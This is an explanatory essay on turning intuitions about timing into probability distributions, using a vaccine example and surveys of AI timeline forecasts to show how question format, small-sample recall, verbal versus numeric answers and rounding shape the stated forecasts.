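# Turning Intuitions About Timing into Probability Distributions, and How Framing and Salience Distort the Result

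## What does it take to state a belief about timing as a probability distribution?

Elicitation means getting a person to state their beliefs as explicit numbers. When the belief is about when something will happen, the result is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the possible dates of the event, including the chance that it never happens. Survey researchers elicit timelines for advances in artificial intelligence, and people make the same kind of estimate, usually less formally, about how long they will live or when a building project will finish. The answers depend on more than the underlying belief. A framing effect is a difference in answers between questions that are logically equivalent or nearly so. A salience effect is a change in judged probability caused by how easily a date or scenario comes to mind, rather than by new evidence. Both are easier to recognize when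 we know what a complete answer would contain.

Suppose a medical researcher says a vaccine is "about ten years off". She may be nearly certain that it will arrive in eight to twelve years, because she knows the trial schedule. She may have very little idea, and mean only that it is as likely to arrive before year ten as after, with a real chance of next year and a real chance of fifty years. She may think that each year brings the same 6.7% chance of a breakthrough, which also gives even odds by year ten. Or she may doubt that anyone will ever make the vaccine, and mean ten years only if someone does.

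These beliefs lead to different forecasts as time passes. If five years go by with no vaccine, the researcher with the trial schedule should now say "about five years off". The one who sees a constant yearly chance should still say "about ten", and keep saying it until a vaccine arrives. For this second researcher, the most likely single year is the next one, at 6.7%, because the vaccine can arrive in the year after that (6.2%) only if it has not already arrived.

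### One belief, written out

The table below gives a complete, invented version of the researcher's belief. The probability spikes in year six because a leading candidate finishes its trials then.

| Years from now | Chance in each year | Chance it has happened by the end of the period | Hazard rate in the period's first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 12% | 22% | 13.3% |
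| 7–10 | 7% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 11–20 | 2% | 70% | 4.0% |
| 21–40 | 0.5% | 80% | 1.7% |
| Never | 20% in total | | |

The third column is the cumulative distribution, F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. It can level off but cannot fall, since a vaccine that exists by year ten also exists by year twenty. Some people's answers break this rule. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) dropped 12 respondents whose probabilities did not rise with time. The probability that the event happens in year t is the increase in F over that year, p(t) = F(t) − F(t − 1).

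A quantile is the date at which the cumulative distribution reaches a chosen probability. Here the 10% quantile is year 5, the 50% quantile (the median) is year 10, and the 75% quantile is year 30. There is no 90% quantile, because the column stops at 80%. The mode, the single most likely date, is year 6. People who state timelines with some care often give a few quantiles and leave the reader to fill in the rest of the curve. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first two dates are seven years apart and the last two are eleven, so his distribution is skewed towards later dates.

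The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

h(t) = p(t) / (1 − F(t − 1))

The hazard rate in year 7 of the table is 7% divided by the 78% chance that there is still no vaccine, or 9.0%. By year 10 it rises to 12.3%, although the chance in the second column stays at 7%. People can easily confuse the hazard rate with the chance in the second column when speaking. "A 7% chance each year" for ten years comes to 70% if the speaker means the second column, but about 52% if she means a hazard rate, because each year's 7% then applies only to the probability left after the earlier years.

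Anyone who gives "never" a probability above zero must also believe that the hazard rate h eventually falls towards zero. The chance that the event has still not happened after t years is the product of (1 − h) over all those years, and the probability of "never" is the limit of that product as t grows. With any constant hazard rate above zero, that limit is zero. The limit is above zero only if h falls quickly enough.

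The mean date causes more trouble. Computing it requires multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results, but "never" has no year to multiply. If the researcher treats "never" as year 1,000, her mean is about 210 years; if she treats it as year 10,000, the mean is about 2,010. Neither figure reflects what she believes. Placing "never" at infinity makes the mean infinite, and leaving it without a value makes the mean undefined, even if the chance of "never" is only one in a thousand. The median stays at year 10 however she treats "never", because half the probability lies at or before that date.

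One solution is to calculate the mean only over cases where the vaccine does arrive, which gives about 12 years for the table. Another is to fit a curve that assumes the vaccine will eventually arrive. Zhang and colleagues fitted each respondent's three answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters whose cumulative probability always eventually reaches 100%. They conceded that this assumption may misrepresent what respondents believe and that it probably makes the fitted curves too steep.

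### What "a two-year timeline" means

So the researcher could defend "six years" (the mode), "ten" (the median) or "twelve" (the conditional mean) without changing her beliefs. Koby Lewis's April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, discusses this ambiguity in talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Lewis first assumed that "I have a two-year timeline" referred to the mean, then noticed that any chance of AGI never arriving makes the mean undefined. That left the conditional mean, the median or some other percentile. Lewis guessed that most people intend the median, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold use it when they specify a measure. Some people may have no particular measure in mind.

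This is a guess about usage, and a reader's comment under the post is evidence against it. The reader thinks in modes, and noted that these tend to make timelines sound shorter. The gap between mode and median can be large. *Updating my AI timelines*, an older forum post, gave a median of about 2047 and a mode around 2035 for an AI-driven surge in economic growth, or an event of comparable significance. The scenario *AI 2027* took its title from its lead author's most likely year, though his median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

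Even with instructions, people can be unsure what an answer means. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked respondents for the median year of their distribution. One participant still had to ask another whether a mark at 2029 meant a 50% chance by 2029. It did, but the poll software had listed the answer as "70% 2026". Adjectives are worse than numbers because their meaning changes over time. "Short timelines" once meant something like 10 to 20 years, according to the forum post *Broad Timelines*, but many defenders of long timelines now expect 10 or 20 years.

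### A median with a condition attached

A date can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated forecasting survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the wave that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year this will happen, assuming it does. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

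The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 under the same assumption.

A person who holds exactly the experts' numbers gives agreement a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Her unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which falls between 2050 and 2065; linear interpolation puts it in the late 2050s. Someone who takes 2050 as her even-odds date therefore puts it several years too early. The mistake is easy to make because the institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and the condition appears only in the text beneath.

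Her remaining 20% includes agreement after 2100 and a world in which AGI exists but most panelists deny it, so it is not a probability of "never" either. The event in the question is the panel's agreement, and the probability that panelists will say something can differ from the probability that it is true. The institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed a confusion of this kind.

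There is a further catch, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across a panel and need not belong to the same expert. Take three invented panelists:

- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2040 and a conditional chance of 80% by 2050.
- Ben gives it 80%, with a conditional median of 2070 and a conditional chance of 20% by 2050.
- Chloe gives it 30%, with a conditional median of 2050 and so a conditional chance of 50% by then.

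The panel's median probability is 80%, which is Ben's, and its median conditional year is 2050, which is Chloe's. Multiplying as before gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the three people's actual chances by 2050 are 76%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. The safe order is to combine each person's answers first and then take the median. The 40% is correct for the imagined individual, but the panel's own median chance by 2050 could be higher or lower.

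Surveyors still report the median across people, because the mean is often absurd. In a 2012–13 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A minority of very late dates can produce such a gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a far more extreme case in a later survey, which asked how many years it would take to reach 90%. The median answer was 50 years, and the mean was about 457,000.

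### Two ways to sample the same curve

Nobody can write down a probability for every year, so surveyors ask for a few points and fill in the rest. A fixed-years question gives dates and asks for the probability that the event will happen by each. A fixed-probabilities question gives probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks for the date by which the event reaches each one. Adamczewski plots years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, so all the fixed-years answers fall on three vertical lines and all the fixed-probabilities answers fall on three horizontal ones.

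A person with a complete and consistent distribution would use the same curve to give probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. Asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, the vaccine researcher would answer 50%, 70% and 80%. Asked for her 10% and 50% dates, she would answer year 5 and year 10. She has no 90% date, and the questionnaire has to allow for that answer. Müller and Bostrom did so with a box marked "never".

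The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, randomly assigns half its respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format. One of its milestones is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round, the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. If respondents had all been reading their answers from a complete distribution already in mind, the two groups should have agreed apart from sampling noise. A later round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, put the overall 50% date at 2042, according to the Hungarian news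 site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

Some people can answer only one of the two questions. A participant in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* was confident about one point on his probability curve but could not fill in the rest. He put the chance of AGI by 2035 far below one in 10,000, yet could not name a median year. He drew random numbers instead, got 2158 and then 2083, and had no grounds for preferring either.

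### Why one unresolved event cannot settle which answer is right

When two formats yield different curves, the usual way to judge which is more accurate is to test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. This test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, so it cannot be applied to a single event that has not yet happened.

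Waiting to see what happens is a slow way to learn which of two forecasts is better. Suppose two curves for the vaccine each have a constant hazard rate, one with a median of 10 years and the other 20. The probability of five years without a vaccine is 71% under the earlier curve and 84% under the later one, so seeing none by then favors the later curve by a factor of only about 1.2. If the vaccine then arrives in exactly year ten, which had a probability of 3.6% under the earlier curve and 2.5% under the later, that is weak evidence for the earlier curve. Such evidence would also help us judge only these two curves, not whether one way of asking is generally better.

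A forecast scored at a single date can score badly even if it was nearly right. Zhang and colleagues describe an event that someone thought likely by July 7, 2020, but that happened a week later. A full distribution gives a probability for every date, so near misses are penalized less, but it still can't be scored until the event happens.

Forecasters can test their accuracy on many nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a group's forecasts for benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) with the year's results, and found the median forecast mostly accurate on those related to AI research and development. Half of the same group expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, but it is too early to check those forecasts. A good record over one year is some reason to give weight to their longer-range forecasts, though the skills may not carry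 over. Grace, Stewart and colleagues write in their 2024 preprint that they "do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other" for ESPAI's two formats, and they gave the two equal weight.

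## Is there already a distribution in the mind before anyone asks for one?

Asking which of ESPAI's two formats is more accurate assumes that respondents already had a belief for both formats to measure. There are three main accounts of what a person does when she answers a survey question like ESPAI's. On the read-out account, she already has a usable distribution and looks up the answer. On the sampling account, she recalls or imagines a handful of cases and bases her answer on them. On the construction account, she had no belief of the required kind, and the question helps to create the one she reports. A good enough question should recover her existing distribution if the read-out account is right, but no question can if the construction account is right.

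### Reading out a stored distribution

The best evidence for the read-out account comes from guesses about everyday quantities. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from the amount so far, such as how long a man who is now 39 will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million will earn in all. Each student saw only one starting value per topic and gave one number. The instructions asked for intuitions rather than complicated calculations.

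Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the answers with those of an ideal statistician who uses Bayes's rule:

p(total | amount so far) ∝ p(amount so far | total) × p(total)

The last term, the prior, is how common each total is in the world, and they took it from sources such as life tables and box-office records. They assumed that we are equally likely to come across a life or a reign at any point in its course, which makes the middle term 1/total for every total at least as large as the amount so far. The ideal guess is the median of the resulting distribution, and it follows a different rule for each shape of prior.

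| Shape of the prior | Example | Ideal guess for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Most values near an average (Gaussian) | Life spans | About 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51; a little above his present age if he is very old |
| Many small values and a few huge ones (power law) | Film earnings | Multiply the amount so far by about 1.5 |
| A hump with a long, thinning tail (Erlang) | Years in the US House of Representatives | Add a fixed number of years to those already served |

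In the vaccine example, the Gaussian rule suits the researcher who knows the trial schedule, and the Erlang rule suits the one who sees a constant yearly chance. Someone who applies the right rule to each topic must know more about the quantity's distribution than its average.

The students did apply the right rules. Their median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the House. They also came close for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve.

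When students predicted how long a pharaoh would reign, they correctly added a constant to the time the pharaoh had already ruled, but the constant was too large. Based on the historical record, the ideal guess adds about 6.5 years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, which is far too long. An ideal statistician who believed this would add about 12.4 years, close to what the first students added. So one group's stated belief about typical reigns accounted for another group's answers to a differently worded question, as we would expect if both groups were drawing on the same stored knowledge.

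Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked the students how long a marriage would last, and 52% said forever. They dropped the topic because their method compares medians, and more than half the answers had no number. A timeline with more than a 50% chance of "never" has no finite median either.

These results are weaker evidence about any one person's mind than they first appear. About forty students saw each starting age in the life-span question, and the analysis used their median answer. If each student had reported a single life span drawn at random from the ideal distribution, the answers would have varied widely, but their median would still have been close to the ideal answer. A group can therefore answer as if it had a full distribution even when each member remembers only one case. Griffiths et al. (2012), defending Bayesian models against critics, say that using such models does not mean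 claiming that particular processes take place inside people's heads.

The topics were also familiar, with many past cases to learn from. For the pharaohs, Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and did not adjust enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt. A forecast of the first human-level AI must rely even more on analogy, and it is much less clear which past events are the right comparison.

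### Drawing a few cases

Suppose someone has followed hundreds of drug trials. According to the naive sampling model, which Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) set out in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, she keeps no summary of how long they took. When we ask about the next trial, she recalls a few past ones, usually about four because short-term memory holds little more, and treats them as a fair picture of all the rest. The sampling is "naive" because she doesn't allow for having so few cases.

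In a small sample, proportions are right on average, but the spread is too narrow. If 30% of all trials finish within five years, then 30% of the trials she recalls will too, averaged over many samples. But four trials usually miss the extremes, so their variance is on average only three-quarters of the true variance. If she gives the shortest and longest of her four trials as a range, the next trial has only a 60% chance of falling inside it. This could explain why people are badly overconfident when they produce a range themselves, yet often fairly realistic when they judge a probability. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) discusses this contrast.

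Small samples may not be the whole explanation, though. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that ranges participants meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 30% to 35% of the time. That is well below 60%, so the participants must also have recalled unrepresentative values, or reported less than the full range of what they recalled.

An experiment in *Naïve Point Estimation* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) tested sampling against read-out more directly. Thirty students learned the revenues of 60 invented companies. Most revenues were near the middle of the scale for half of the students, and very low or very high for the rest. The students then guessed the revenues of companies they had never seen, and finally estimated how many of the original 60 fell into each of ten equal intervals.

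In the group with two peaks, 87% of the students reproduced both peaks when they filled in the intervals. But when they guessed revenues for new companies, only 7% produced guesses with two peaks. The two middle intervals, where revenues were rarest, received 27% of the guesses for new companies and 7% of the guesses for companies the students had studied. These students could describe the distribution when asked about proportions, yet they often guessed values they knew to be unlikely.

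A student with the whole distribution in mind might still guess the middle to avoid a large error. Lindskog and colleagues addressed this in two later experiments by strongly rewarding guesses close to the true value, and they report that the results still supported sampling. In the first experiment, a model in which each guess came from four remembered cases fitted the group's answers much better than one that used everything the students had stored. The advantage was less certain when they fitted the models to each student separately (p = .07).

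This matters for timelines with two peaks. A forecaster may think that human-level AI will arrive within ten years if current methods are enough, and otherwise not for fifty. If she averages a few imagined futures, she may answer "thirty years", a date she considers unlikely. A small sample also makes the two peaks hard for her to notice. Four draws from a two-peaked distribution will often include too few from one peak to reveal it, and Lindskog and colleagues show that such samples look, on average, as if they came from a distribution with a single peak.

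### How a small sample pulls probabilities towards 50%

A person who reports the proportion of cases in a small sample will often give absurd answers. If she imagines one throw at a coconut and it hits, she would report a 100% chance of hitting. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people correct for this by, in effect, adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample before reporting. With b = 1, one hit in one throw becomes two hits in three throws, so she reports 67%.

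Let p be the underlying belief, by which Zhu and colleagues mean the proportion she would find if she could sample forever. If she draws N cases, her report averages

(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 5 and b = 1, a belief of 5% produces an average report of (0.25 + 1)/7, or about 18%. A belief of 95% produces an average of about 82%, and a belief of 50% stays at 50%. On any one occasion she finds between zero and five successes among her five cases, so she can report only 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% or 86%. If her underlying belief is 5%, she will report 14% about three-quarters of the time and 29% most of the rest.

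The table below applies the formula to the vaccine timeline from the previous section.

| Vaccine exists by | Underlying belief | Average report, N = 5, b = 1 | Average report, N = 5, b = 0.27 | Average report, N = 20, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 10% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| Year 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Year 20 | 70% | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| Year 40 | 80% | 71% | 77% | 77% |

The reported curve is flatter than the belief behind it. It gives too high a chance of an early vaccine and too low a chance of one by year 40, although the median stays the same. The distortion depends heavily on b. Zhu and colleagues allowed b to be as high as 1 when they fitted the model, but estimated it at 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". The last two columns are almost identical, so average answers alone are not enough to tell a small sample with a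 weak correction from a larger sample with a strong one.

The corrected answers also don't add up. In the vaccine timeline, each year from 11 to 20 has a 2% chance, for a total of 20%. If we asked about the ten years separately, with N = 5 and b = 1, the average report would be about 16% for each year, and the ten averages would add up to 157%. Zhu and colleagues accept this incoherence because the correction gives better individual estimates from small samples.

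A rival model, Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise", makes the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler for simple events, but without any correction. In this model, people misread each remembered case with probability d, counting a failure as a success or the reverse. The average report is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which equals the Bayesian sampler's when d = b/(N + 2b). For N = 5 and b = 1, d is one in seven. The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, so Zhu and colleagues asked students about English weather. The Bayesian sampler fit average answers better for 40 of 59 students in one experiment and 52 of 84 in the other. When the researchers fitted the whole spread of each student's answers, the sampler did better only if they assumed small samples. With larger samples, the models tied in one experiment and the noise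 model fit better in the other.

Both models assume that people sample cases, so the spread of a person's repeated answers can be used to estimate how many cases they draw. If someone samples five cases about an event she considers 50% likely and corrects with b = 1, her answers should have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With larger samples, they would vary less. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* used this method with both models and estimated fewer than ten cases per judgement in each.

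*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an account that doesn't involve these small samples. In it, the mind represents a probability directly, as a noisy signal that is more precise near 0% and 100%, and then infers the most likely value from that signal. The model predicted new data better than several competing models in tasks such as judging relative frequencies and pricing lotteries. But those tasks show people a proportion or tell them the odds, which gives the mind a definite probability to represent. People estimating the date of an invention aren't given anything comparable.

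The weather experiments have a related limit. The students had lived through many icy days, but a forecaster has to imagine cases of human-level AI arriving because it has never happened. Zhu and colleagues note that cases drawn from memory or imagination tend to depend on one another. Five imagined futures that start from the same news story may contain little more information than one.

### Building the answer when asked

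In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) propose that people construct their beliefs about how long they will live when asked to judge it, and that irrelevant features of the question influence those beliefs. Their evidence is a framing effect in which people predicted longer lives for themselves when asked about living to a certain age than when asked about dying by it.

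This thesis would be weaker if people gave matching answers to questions that differ only in wording, if they gave the same answer months later after forgetting the first one, or if their answers matched choices they had made before anyone asked, such as how much to save for old age. The 17-year gap between answers under ESPAI's two randomly assigned question formats supports the thesis.

However, a framing effect does not show that people had no belief beforehand. On the sampling account, different wording can bring different cases to mind and so change the answer, even if the person's memories stay the same. The construction thesis is therefore more plausible in a weak form, in which people have relevant knowledge in advance but the question affects how they select and combine it. This is close to the naive sampling model, which *Are All Data Created Equal?* compares with "lazy" algorithms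 in computing that do no work on stored data until a query arrives.

The strong form of this view, that the question supplies nearly everything, is hard to reconcile with the pharaoh results. Hardly any of the students can have had an opinion about a king who had ruled for exactly 11 years, so they must have constructed their answers on the spot. Yet those answers followed the right rule and agreed with what other students believed about typical reigns. The framing and pharaoh results are consistent if people build their answers from knowledge they already have. The wording should then matter more when people know less, and they may know very little that bears on a technology without precedent.

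### What the unspoken belief might look like

The native format of a belief is the form it has in the mind before the person puts it in words or numbers. We can learn little about it from the experiments above, because they record only answers. Most of what we know comes from introspection, and people may be wrong about how they reach their own judgements. Their descriptions are still useful, because each suggests a different way a timeline could be incomplete.

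One possibility is that a forecaster starts with only a feeling of how near an event is. That is enough to put some events in order, such as a new vaccine before a Mars colony, and to reject some dates as far too late. But the feeling has no units, and nothing in it corresponds to 10% or 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has declined to translate his intuitions about AI timing into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions.

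Another format is a set of imagined sequences of events, each ending on a date. The sampling account depends on this format when the event is unprecedented. It yields a probability only if the person imagines several sequences and counts them, because a single sequence, however detailed, gives only one date.

A third is a sense of yearly risk. One LessWrong reader compared the danger from AI to being forced to fire a revolver at one's own head every Thanksgiving, with the number of rounds depending on things like the state of AI research and how many chips Google owns. The reader was arguing that looking for a way out of the game is better than calculating the year of one's death, but the comparison also describes a hazard rate. If the revolver has six chambers and always holds one round, the chance of death passes 50% in the fourth year and is 67% by the sixth. If someone adds a round each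 year, it passes 50% in the third year and reaches 100% by the sixth. The first year's risk is the same either way, so a person who senses only this year's danger does not yet have a timeline.

The belief may also be a readiness to act. Suppose a health ministry can spend $30 million now on freezers that will save it $100 million if the vaccine arrives within ten years. Buying them makes financial sense if the chance of that is above 30%. An official who feels ready to sign the order is acting as if the chance is that high, but she might say 35% or 90% if asked. She may also feel ready because of caution or pressure from colleagues rather than a belief about dates.

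### A belief with no single median

The participant in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* who could not choose between 2158 and 2083 may not have had a single median. On one view, a belief like his is imprecise, meaning that a set of distributions fits it equally well. A forecaster can be very uncertain without being imprecise. If she gives a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2150, she is very uncertain but has a single median. An imprecise forecaster might accept every median from 2040 to 2050 and have no grounds for choosing among them.

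Slightly improving one of two bets can help distinguish a belief that they are equally likely to pay out from an imprecise belief. Suppose a forecaster cannot choose between $100 if AGI arrives by 2045 and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Raising the coin's prize to $101 should make her choose the coin if she thinks the chances are exactly equal, but she may still be unable to choose if her belief is imprecise.

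The main argument for imprecision is that an intuition deserves only as much trust as the process that produced it. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, so they have reason to trust the difference between 60% and 70%. AGI forecasters get no such feedback on the event itself. A person who has studied AI progress may have good reason to prefer a median of 2030 to one of 2060, but no reason to prefer 2040 to 2050. If she named a single year, she would be claiming more precision than her evidence supports. Giving a range raises a similar problem, because she may be no better able to defend 2040 and 2050 as its endpoints than 2045 as a median.

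The usual reply is that decisions force trade-offs, whether or not anyone states a number. If the ministry's range for a vaccine within ten years is 35% to 60%, every value in it favors buying the freezers, so the imprecision doesn't affect the decision. If the range is 20% to 60%, some values favor buying and others do not, but the ministry must still choose. Without a number, it can also contradict itself, for example by refusing the freezers at $30 million in March and then paying $40 million in June for a contract that would save the same $100 million in the same circumstances. No single probability justifies both choices, and an official who had written one down would be more likely to notice the contradiction.

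Defenders of imprecision can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief. The ministry could adopt 30% as a working figure, or follow a rule such as guarding against the worst case, and apply either one consistently to every purchase. The reply therefore gives a good reason to use numbers in decisions, but it does not show that anyone had a particular number in mind beforehand.

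A forecaster who says 2040 on Monday and 2050 on Friday may have an imprecise belief, or she may have a definite one but answer from a small new sample of cases each time. Asking her repeatedly could in principle separate the two explanations. If she is sampling, her average answer should settle down as the answers accumulate, while imprecision gives no reason to expect that. The test would be hard to run because she would soon remember her earlier answers.

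## What information is lost when an intuition becomes numbers?

The vaccine researcher's belief changes several times before it becomes part of a published forecast. She puts a feeling into words or a number, and usually rounds the number. Analysts then draw a curve through a few of her answers and combine it with other people's curves. Each step loses information, but some losses matter far more than others.

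### From a feeling to words or a number

*Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (Windschitl and Wells, 1996) compared verbal answers such as "very likely" with numeric ones such as "80% chance" in three experiments. In the first, the verbal answers were more sensitive to changes in conditions that affect how uncertain people feel. In the second, they better predicted which of several options with unknown outcomes a person preferred, and in the third, what people intended to do. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) also found that a non-numerical measure of risk best predicted intentions, and that stories about single cases influenced this measure most.

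Windschitl and Wells think that asking for a number prompts people to reason from rules, while asking for words leaves more room for intuition. One such rule is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, tested how this rule affects people's answers. He gave 440 students scenarios in which exactly one of several outcomes had to happen. In one scenario, two politicians were the last candidates for an award. Some students read that both looked like strong contenders, and others read that neither did. They rated each candidate's chances on an 11-point scale that ran either from 0% to 100% or from "impossible" to "certain". Windschitl scored each answer from 0 to 10 and added up the scores for all the outcomes.

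| Scenario | Outcomes | Numeric total, weak → strong evidence | Verbal total, weak → strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician of the year | 2 | 9.9 → 10.5 | 10.3 → 12.4 |
| Profession | 2 | 10.0 → 10.5 | 11.3 → 12.0 |
| Senate race | 3 | 11.5 → 12.6 | 16.9 → 19.2 |
| Four suspects | 4 | 13.2 → 13.2 | 19.4 → 21.5 |

A total of 10 on the numeric scale means that the percentages add up to 100%. With two outcomes, the students who used percentages stayed close to that total whether the evidence was strong or weak. The verbal total for the politicians rose by 2.1 points when both candidates looked strong. We can compare how far the verbal and numeric totals moved, but not the totals themselves, because "quite likely" may not mean 80%. The verbal totals moved further in three of the four scenarios, and the two moved by nearly the same amount in the profession scenario.

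Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgement, has a formula that shows what the percentages left out. If s(A) and s(B) are the strength of the evidence for two rival outcomes, the judged probability of A is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Two weak candidates with a support of 2 each get a probability of 50% each, and so do two strong ones with a support of 8 each, because dividing each candidate's support by the total removes information about how large the total was. Similarly, a researcher who knows many good reasons to expect a vaccine within ten years and many good reasons not to will say 50%, and so may a researcher who knows almost nothing either way.

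Evidence is mixed on whether stating numbers changes how people think, as well as what they report. Five experiments in *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it* (Windschitl, 1996) did not provide the expected support for the idea that stating numbers first changes people's later judgments and decisions. A choice task in Windschitl's 2000 paper did show such a change.

Some of what the numbers leave out is error. Windschitl describes a raffle from his earlier work with Wells in which a person holds 22 tickets and other people hold 56. When people described in words how sure they felt of winning, their answers depended partly on whether one rival held many of those 56 tickets or several rivals held equal shares. Their numeric estimates hardly changed, which is correct because the chance is 22 in 78, or 28%, in both cases. The verbal answers may therefore predict what a person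 will do better than the numeric estimates, even though the numeric estimates reflect the chance of winning more accurately.

*Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood* (Windschitl, 2003) proposes asking people first what they believe the objective chance of an event is, then how likely it feels. The two answers can conflict. Participants who read that 12% of women have a disease felt that women were more vulnerable when the rate among men was 4% than when it was 20%. Similarly, a forecaster may believe that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years and still feel that it is imminent, particularly if everyone around her thinks the chance is 2%.

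Words lose information too, mostly when readers interpret them. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, reports an experiment in which readers' interpretations of phrases such as "very likely" matched the intended meaning 32% of the time on average, and 66% when the text gave a numeric range in brackets. But words also carry hints that a bare number does not. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, by Dhami and Mandel, points out that verbal probabilities have a direction. "There is some chance of a vaccine by 2030" and "a vaccine by 2030 is doubtful" could both mean 25%, but the first encourages a health ministry to prepare and the second encourages it to wait.

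### Rounding, and the 50% that means "no idea"

Surveys that ask people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often get a surprising number of answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced these answers to questions that let people give any number. Some respondents write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", or that they have no idea. In their two studies, the excess disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options.

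In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. Answers from people who said they did not know were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so those answers contained less information about survival.

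A better response scale reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily reveal a belief. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults either to type a number or to click on a line from 0% to 100%, in some cases with a magnifier. Those who clicked gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well the answers matched people's health and behavior, the line did slightly better. But *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, by Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), suggests that people who would have written "fifty-fifty" may click anywhere on the line, which makes their ignorance harder to spot than if they had answered 50%.

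This ambiguity is awkward for a timeline, where 50% marks the median. If a respondent says "50% by 2045" but means that she has no idea, an analyst will still record 2045 as her median.

Other round answers are easier to interpret. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed in 2010 inferring how coarsely a person rounds from her answers to many questions. If she has only ever answered 0, 50 or 100, her 50 could stand for anything from 25 to 75. If she uses every multiple of ten, her 50 probably means 45 to 55. This works only if rounding is a stable habit. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) found that individual rounding patterns changed little between waves of the US Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and about 5% did the opposite.

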